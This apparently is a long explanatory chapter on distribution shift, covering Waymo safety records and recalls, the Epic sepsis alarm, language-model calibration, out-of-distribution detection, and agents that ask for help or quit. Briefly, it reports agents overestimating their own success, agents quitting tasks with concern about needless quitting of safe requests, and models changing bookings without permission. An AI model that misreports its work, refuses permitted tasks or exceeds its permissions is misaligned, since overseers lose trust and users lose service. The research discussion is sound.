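By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. About three crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

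The human figure comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo weights this figure toward the areas where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. Shimodaira's weights correct for covariate shift in the same way. Waymo also raises the human count to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%.

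Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the higher risk at night, because the mileage data don't include the time of day. The human average also includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics therefore think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But insurance data suggest that newer equipment isn't the main reason for Waymo's better record. In a study Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

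For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared automated cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, they read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small enough for chance to matter.

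### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction is within the distribution of ordinary driving, but in its tail. Every regular driver eventually encounters it, though it makes up a small share of miles driven.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It described what later went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 cars for new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might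 be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The new software did not solve the problem. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one of the eight, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its ban on 11 November and made it public six days later. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

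Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November. It had no software fix yet, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so it temporarily kept the cars off freeways. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after that update. A third weakness was that on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

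A likely reason such fixes fall short is that closures combine signs, cones, lighting, workers and police in so many ways. Software that handles every closure in the company's records may still fail at a new arrangement. Waymo blamed the autumn incidents on "unusual circumstances", which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Why the average missed the problem

The 82% figure doesn't cover the roads where these incidents happened. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison. The study by Teoh and colleagues includes no freeway driving either. Both analyses count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything.

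Even a comparison that included freeways could easily miss a serious weakness. Suppose construction closures made up 0.1% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and its cars had injury crashes there at twenty times the average human rate. That would add about 20 crashes and lower the overall reduction from 82% to 80%. The new figure would give readers no reason to suspect a problem, but road workers at those closures would be in much greater danger. Rare portable X-rays barely changed the classifier's training error for the same reason.

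The incidents also came in clusters. All 13 of the spring incidents in Waymo's filing happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers would each have made their own decision. A long record of safe driving by the fleet is therefore less reassuring than the same number of miles by unconnected drivers. Many of the fleet's miles tested the software on the same streets, and one unfamiliar closure can mislead a whole fleet within hours.

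Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars behind its safety record may differ from those on the road today. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent and that splitting the record by software version would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling versions makes the average crash rate more precise but makes it harder to tell whether a particular update helped or did harm.

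### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

The best-known failure of this kind in medicine involved an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed a model using about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis from their health record, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

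Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a typical alarm setting, the model raised an alert for 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

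A change of hospital is only one possible reason for the gap. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the difference may be concept shift. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order predicts sepsis for the same reason that surgical ink predicts skin cancer. Including it raises the model's score on past records but gives the doctor little new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspected infection.

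The covid-19 pandemic then changed the patient population. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. Nurses and doctors had to deal with all the extra alerts, but the study didn't measure how many were false, and some people with severe covid do develop sepsis.

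Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis, stopped relying on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. With that advice, Epic largely gave up on the idea that one set of parameters would work in every hospital.

### Exam questions and real patients

Language models now pass medical exams easily, but their scores depend partly on the form of the questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have chosen the new option, since the diagnosis was no longer listed. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3, an older type of model that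 answers without a long chain of thought.

As with arithmetic in base nine, the altered version may be harder as well as less familiar, because the model has to reject every other option. Doctors' scores on the same questions would show how much harder it is. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and the smaller drop for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that reasoning models handle such changes better.

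In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested a change that any medical chatbot will face, from written scenarios to conversations with people. They wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them directly to three language models, which named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. They then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one of the scenarios. Some consulted one of the models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

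Both tests used the same medical facts, but the models received different input. The scenarios contained all the relevant symptoms in tidy prose, whereas people often left some out. People also didn't always take up a correct suggestion. The models' scores on complete scenarios therefore greatly overestimated how much the models would help the public. The study is unusually informative because it also measured how people did without the AI.

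### The transferability dispute in biology

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that biologists often treat a good test score as evidence that a model will work wherever it is used. This assumes that the test pictures vary in the same ways as those the model will process in use. For a camera that photographs passing animals, distance, angle, background and the other species nearby can all change. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray think there are too many possible combinations for any test set to cover.

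Tabak and colleagues trained a network on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 US studies. It was about 97% accurate on pictures like those it was trained on, but its accuracy on datasets from elsewhere ranged from 36% to 91%. For someone setting up cameras in a new forest, the width of that range is a bigger problem than its lowest value, because they can't predict from the 97% where in the range their own site will fall.

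In another of their examples, a study of bird flocks, the models that scored best on standard computer vision measures were not the most accurate when researchers checked the birds' positions by hand. Distribution shift isn't needed to explain this result, because a standard score can measure something other than what a biologist needs.

Miller and colleagues found that, for many shifts, accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. A test score can greatly overestimate how well a model will do after a shift and still help someone choose the better of two models, although even this sometimes fails, as it did with the tumour slides. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go too far in concluding that most, and perhaps all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly controlled uses. Their article makes an argument and reports no new experiment, and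 it leaves out the evidence against its conclusion.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray sensibly recommend that researchers publish their test pictures and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want journals to require links to online tools where readers can try a model on their own labelled pictures, as some open-source sites already allow. In their view, the only true evaluation of a model for the place where it will be used is a test on data from that place.

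A local test also gives a poor estimate of accuracy on rare cases. An ecologist who labels 500 pictures from a new site will get a good estimate of the model's accuracy on deer if most of the pictures show deer. But if only two show a rare cat, the ecologist will learn almost nothing about how well the model finds the cat, even though the cat may be the reason for the cameras.

### Causes, missing reports and human drivers

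Records from real use include real harm and situations that no test designer thought of, but it can be hard to tell from them why a system failed. Waymo said that in the May incidents its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Unfamiliarity is a plausible cause if the software didn't recognise the zone. But if it recognised the cones and gave more weight to something else, the fault lay in how it ranked the dangers, and training it on more pictures of cones might not help.

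Another November recall followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car had stopped when an officer signalled, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Because the car had responded correctly to the signal, the problem may have been a failure to keep acting on it once the officer was out of sight, rather than the rarity of traffic police. That kind of failure could happen in much more ordinary situations.

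Records of robotaxi incidents are uneven. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that the federal crash data contained no incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, though Waymo's recall filing lists six. The six are missing because the federal data cover only crashes, and those cars didn't hit anything. In June 2025, the regulator also raised its thresholds for reporting crashes, which excluded many minor incidents. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo.

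Publicity, on the other hand, can make self-driving cars look worse than they are compared with human drivers. A video of the Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol circulated widely online. A human driver who wanders into a closed lane rarely gets that much attention, and the recall filing doesn't include a figure for how often people do it. Eleven incidents in six weeks may be many more than human drivers would have over the same distance, or fewer, so the count alone doesn't show that people do better. The danger to construction workers is still reason enough to stop the cars while Waymo fixes the fault.

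Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Its researchers instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the researchers chose only situations in which people had failed, so they couldn't find ones that people handle easily and the software doesn't, such as a row of cones across a lane.

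Single accidents are also hard to judge without a comparison to human drivers. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* records that the child had minor injuries, and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A careful human driver might have been going very slowly there, or might have hit the child at a higher speed. For closed lanes, at least, the comparison would be fairly easy to get. Cameras at a sample of freeway closures could count how many human drivers and how many robotaxis pass, and how many of each enter the closed lanes.

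## Can a system recognise and handle unfamiliar inputs?

If a robotaxi's software could recognise an arrangement of cones as unlike anything in its training data, the car could slow down or call for help before it had worked out which lane was open. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A system can detect an unfamiliar input without knowing the right way to handle it, but detection is only useful if enough of the inputs it flags really are unfamiliar and the system can do something safe in response.

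### How a detector works

A detector scores how typical an input is and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. If the X-ray classifier gives "pneumonia" 98%, the film counts as typical. If it gives its two answers 55% and 45%, the film may set off the alarm. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, even when none of the classes fits. A classifier for cats and dogs may therefore label a fox "dog" with 97% probability, and the fox would count as typical.

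Another score measures how far an input lies from the training examples inside the network. Let $z$ be the list of numbers that a late layer produces for the input, $\mu$ the average of those lists for one class of training examples, and $\Sigma$ a table of how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

This distance is roughly a count of standard deviations, so a small departure matters more in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that fail without any error message. It compares each step of a run with steps from successful runs and uses the largest distance as the run's score.

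The distance can only reflect features that the network has learned to represent. For example, the network that sorted stars and moons by position might well group a triangle in the top right corner with the stars.

A likelihood score comes from a model trained to estimate how probable each input is. The most probable input can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Real sequences have about 600 heads, so a system should flag 1,000 in a row as unusual.

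All these scores work poorly where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) points out that no detector can learn to distinguish them there. The gradually brightened photographs were an example of this.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs while raising a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms are real. A detector's AUC does not reflect this problem, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

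A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector would catch only 60% of unfamiliar inputs at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. It would raise about 160 alarms per million inputs, 60 of them real. Staff could probably handle that many, but the detector would miss 40 unfamiliar inputs instead of five.

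Detection is much easier when a shift affects many inputs at once. Among 1,000 familiar X-rays, the original detector would raise about ten alarms and rarely more than 20. If a new scanner made half the X-rays unfamiliar, the detector would raise about 480. A hospital could notice the increase within a day, even if it couldn't trust any single alarm.

Models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly, so even an accurate warning that an input is unfamiliar may not be worth acting on. Estimating the probability that the model is wrong is more useful than detecting unfamiliarity. It is also more practical for language models, since *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) notes that detecting unfamiliar inputs is much harder when researchers can see only part of the training distribution.

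### Confidence after a shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes under distribution shift. They distorted the CIFAR-10 test pictures in 16 ways at five strengths each, making 80 test sets. For each set, they grouped a network's answers by confidence, then averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups to get the expected calibration error.

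An ordinary network's calibration error was at least 29 percentage points on the worst quarter of the distorted sets. A standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant using held-back data from the training distribution. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but still left an error of at least 18 points on the worst quarter, because the constant doesn't reflect how far accuracy will fall on unfamiliar pictures.

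Averaging the outputs of ten networks trained from different random starting points did better, and the corresponding figure was 11 points. Networks that differ only by chance, like the 50 copies of ResNet-50, give different outputs on unfamiliar pictures, so their average becomes less confident. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help on the stronger distortions.

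Ensembles were still overconfident when no available answer was right. Ovadia and colleagues trained them to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on DNA from those classes and 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were correct. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that networks tend to become less confident as inputs grow less familiar, because confidence can fall and still be too high if accuracy falls faster.

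### Can language models predict their own mistakes?

A language model can state how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The researchers also built a test with adjustable difficulty. The model guesses the age at which a person will die, given their sex and current age, and estimates the chance that its guess is close enough. The true chance comes from life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models estimated a 34.2% chance of success on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. They were underconfident when the task was easy. People show the same pattern, and one simple explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty but not strongly enough.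 Overconfidence would then be worst on hard questions, and unfamiliar questions are often hard. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an error of about 4 points compared with 15 for the others.

Newer models can be well calibrated on short questions. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. They scored stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,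 was one of the newest.

Predicting success on long tasks is harder. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. They then asked each agent's model, in a separate run, to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. The AUC here measures how well these estimates separate successes from failures, and random guessing gives 0.5.

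| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These estimates are too high, and they barely separate good work from bad. The overestimation is easy to correct. Rescaling GPT's estimates with a simple formula cut their calibration error from 42 points to 1. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so a manager would still have little idea which work to check. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more on failed tasks, which would help a manager find bad work, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

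*Blind Spots* (2026) found overconfidence again in October, when models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. Their overestimates ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B, and were slightly larger on a harder set of tasks.

Training can improve calibration, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems and found that they also became better calibrated on science and trivia questions. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) examined separate models trained to judge another model's answers. These models improved calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but not consistently on unfamiliar code and factual questions. A confidence estimate is a prediction from a trained model, so distribution shift can make it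 less reliable too.

### Asking for help and quitting

In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that developers should accept distribution shift as unavoidable and build systems that respond to it cautiously. In one of Plaut's examples, a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If there is now a vase on the worktop, the training data can't settle whether breaking it matters, so the robot needs information from outside. Asking a person when in doubt takes far less of that person's time than constant supervision.

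One of the agenda's projects tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert "mentor" for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when to do so. The baseline rule was to hand over at random at the start of a level.

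The agent did best with two simple rules. Under one, it asked for help when its highest action probability was low. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including ensembles, did no better than the random baseline. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors are usually used to detect.

The step-by-step rule works because the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked for help. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 500 in 99%. An agent that has missed the coin is stuck at the wall, so it nearly always gets help eventually. But this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, it would usually die before asking.

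*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents are safer when they can quit a task. It ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details, and another language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the agents they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

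The models behind this average differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Its helpfulness score hardly fell, perhaps because it started at about 1.0 and Claude mostly quit tasks it would have handled badly. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the same instructions.

Plaut points out that the experiment didn't include a comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting. It also used only tasks designed to be risky, so it couldn't measure how often the agents would quit safe ones. Most requests in ordinary use are safe, so needless quitting could be much more common than useful quitting, as in the example of one unfamiliar input in 10,000.

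A system can also catch a mistake and still fail the task. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a "critic" model checked an agent's use of unfamiliar tools and accurately caught the kind of error it was built to detect. The agent still completed only about 2% of tasks, because most of its failures had other causes.

### When there is no one to ask

To illustrate the problem of learning alone, Plaut describes a choice between two actions, one leading to permanent reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent failure ("Hell"). An agent with no other information can't learn which is which without risking Hell, so no trial-and-error method can guarantee a good result.

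A mentor removes this difficulty. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. If the number of requests equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, a task the CoinRun detectors failed at.

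Without a mentor, the agent needs a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Suppose its learned behaviour earns a reward $r$ on a fully familiar input, and the reward can fall by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from that input. At distance $d$ the behaviour earns at least $r - Ld$, so it does no harm up to distance $r/L$. Sarah Liaw and Plaut used this kind of reasoning to develop an algorithm that explores cautiously around familiar inputs and uses the fallback further out. They proved that its average performance approaches the best possible, provided that rewards never drop suddenly with distance and inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution.

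Many real systems have no safe fallback. A car that stops in a fast freeway lane may cause a crash, and a sepsis alarm that fails to sound leaves the patient untreated. The best action may be one that keeps other options open, such as slowing down well before a closure, but that requires the system to recognise the problem early. Human help can also run short, because if a whole fleet can't handle the same closure, all the cars will call the same few remote workers at once.

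### Adapting to new conditions

A system can adjust to a change in its inputs instead of stopping. Suppose a new scanner makes every X-ray darker. A hospital can measure the average brightness of a few hundred new films and rescale them to match the old ones, without needing any diagnoses. Some methods rescale the numbers inside the network in much the same way.

The correction can make results worse if the films look different because the patients are sicker. Fluid in the lungs shows up as white patches, so matching the old average would remove part of the evidence of disease. If the hospital has changed its definition of pneumonia, the films will look the same as before, and nothing in them will show that the system needs adjusting. Adapting without correct answers therefore depends on knowing what kind of shift has happened. It also requires enough new inputs to measure the change, so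 it works better for a new hospital than for a single unusual patient.

A system can sometimes adapt to unfamiliar inputs using only unlabelled experience. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the altered levels of the game of the same name, without any information about rewards, and pursued the coin correctly. But a simple game offers far fewer possible goals than a hospital or a city street.

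Feedback makes adaptation easier. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine coding jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could decline a job at no cost. They chose jobs so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, came to accept about half the jobs, and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet's greater caution let it use its limited ability to tell which jobs it could do, though that ability had not improved. All the models made reasonable decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from overconfidence.

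This kind of learning, like the exploration that helped the best models in ARC-AGI-3, requires failures that are minor enough to repeat.

### Manufacturing rare examples

Developers can also train a system on more varied examples before it goes into use, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. Broader web data did this for CLIP, but the web can't supply examples of events that have never happened. A little artificial variety is sometimes enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of a CoinRun level during training was enough to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the wall, and the agent learned to find the coin anywhere.

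*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* presents StormGen, a model that takes the opening hours of a storm and generates many ways it could continue. Its developers used hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. For one test, they removed the 96 stretches of storm with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

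StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. For Harvey, the developers supplied a single hour of rainfall and generated 64 continuations. The median continuation put 268 mm of rain on two Houston watersheds over the next 24 hours, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data, though the reference figure was within the range of the continuations. The developers say StormGen's storms need calibrating before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

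This looks more encouraging than the failure of Sun and colleagues' networks on Category 5 storms, but StormGen's task was easier in one important way. Its developers told it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to work out that a storm will become extreme. They also designed StormGen for testing flood defences, and did not show that training on its storms improves a forecasting model.

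Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from an ordinary hurricane and search for small changes to the surrounding weather that would have made it extreme. Their model was Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. They used a weather simulator through which a computer can trace how each starting value affects the forecast, and adjusted those values to reduce

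$$J = (h - g)^2 + \alpha\,\overline{\Delta^2}$$

Here $h$ measures the forecast pressure near Sandy's landfall, $g$ is a very low target, and $\overline{\Delta^2}$ is the average squared change to the starting weather. A further term suppresses noise. The method uses gradient descent to adjust the starting weather instead of a network's parameters.

After 1,000 rounds of adjustment to the starting weather, the simulated Hurricane Fiona of 2022 turned west and reached the target with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The real Fiona went north to Canada. Adjusting four other hurricanes produced similar storms, with pressures of 922 to 936 hPa. The result depends on $\alpha$, the penalty for changing the starting weather. Multiplying it by five weakened the altered Fiona to about 940 hPa, and removing it strengthened the storm to 896 hPa. None of 1,000 random changes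 of similar size produced a comparable storm, so a targeted search can find storms that random sampling would almost never find.

It is much less certain that the real atmosphere could produce them. The simulator's grid points are about 300 km apart, too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 985 to 990 hPa for most of the two days, while the real figure was 930 to 935. Versions with finer grids still produced a storm stronger than Sandy, at 927 and 929 hPa, which is reassuring. But part of the simulator is a neural network trained on ERA5, so the simulator may also extrapolate badly. A search for the most extreme outcome can also exploit the simulator's errors, because an error that deepens the storm lowers $J$ as effectively as real physics does.

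A model trained on simulated storms would also learn the simulation's errors. StormGen's developers could check their work by withholding Harvey only because Harvey had happened. For a storm that nobody has observed, there are no measurements to compare with the simulation. The best available check is whether simulators built in different ways agree, and Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating their storms in detailed physics-based models.

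Even with accurate examples, developers would still have to decide how many to include. A model trained on too many superstorms would predict them too often, which is another case of label shift. A hospital can correct for label shift by measuring its own disease rate, but nobody knows the rate of a storm that has never occurred.

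## Will more capable AI help with rare, high-stakes cases?

More capable models make fewer mistakes on average, but they may not improve as much in the rare situations where a mistake does great harm. The pessimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train and test AI mostly on common tasks.
2. Rare, critical situations differ from common tasks.
3. Models do worse as inputs become less like their training data.
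4. Improvement on common tasks carries over only weakly to situations that differ from them.
5. Therefore, the benefits of more capable AI will arrive last in the situations where mistakes matter most.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which people often leave out. A model could do worse in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones and still improve just as quickly in both.

### Fewer errors, almost as much harm

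Suppose one case in 10,000 is critical. An error in an ordinary case costs 1 unit, and an error in a critical case costs 100,000. The expected harm per case is

$$H = (1-q)\,e_o c_o + q\,e_c c_c$$

where $q$ is the share of critical cases, $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the error rates in ordinary and critical cases, and $c_o$ and $c_c$ are the costs of an error. A developer then replaces the system with a better one:

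| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary cases | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors in critical cases | 50% | 40% |
| Errors overall | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Harm from ordinary errors, per 10,000 cases | 200 | 20 |
| Harm from critical errors, per 10,000 cases | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Total expected harm | 50,200 | 40,020 |

The overall error rate falls about tenfold, but expected harm falls by only 20%, because ordinary errors caused just 0.4% of the harm to begin with.

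The result depends on the assumed numbers. If a critical error caused 1,000 units of harm instead of 100,000, the same improvement would cut expected harm by 40%. The most important assumption is that the error rate in critical cases falls only from 50% to 40% while the error rate in ordinary cases falls tenfold.

### Testing the premises

Developers mostly measure average performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of AI agents report a single success rate, so a formatting slip and a deleted file count as equal failures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but their overall reliability score rose only a little. That score combines consistency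 between runs, robustness to small changes and how well a model predicts its own success.

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of that score because an average would hide rare but severe errors. They measured it separately and found that recent models broke the customer-service rules, for example by changing a booking without permission, much less often than earlier ones. Calibration improved too. They suggest that developers had deliberately worked on both. If so, developers can change what they train for, and the first premise describes a habit rather than a fixed limit.

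The weak progress on consistency is less discouraging than it looks, because a model can become far more useful on hard tasks while its consistency score falls. The score for each task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so a model that fails every time scores 1 and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

The second premise is true of only some rare situations. A freeway closure is rare for a robotaxi, but it consists mostly of familiar objects. Heat that breaks one town's record may be ordinary somewhere else. The third premise has the most evidence, though some tests that look out-of-distribution turn out to be easy.

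For many shifts, when models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data on a logit scale, the points lie close to a straight line. The slope of that line was about 0.9 between AlexNet and the best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2. If critical cases followed a line with the same slope, raising ordinary accuracy from 98% to 99.8%, a logit increase of 2.32, would raise the logit of critical accuracy by about 2.09. Critical accuracy would then rise from 50% to 89%. Critical errors would fall to 11% instead of 40%, and expected harm would fall by 78% instead of 20%.

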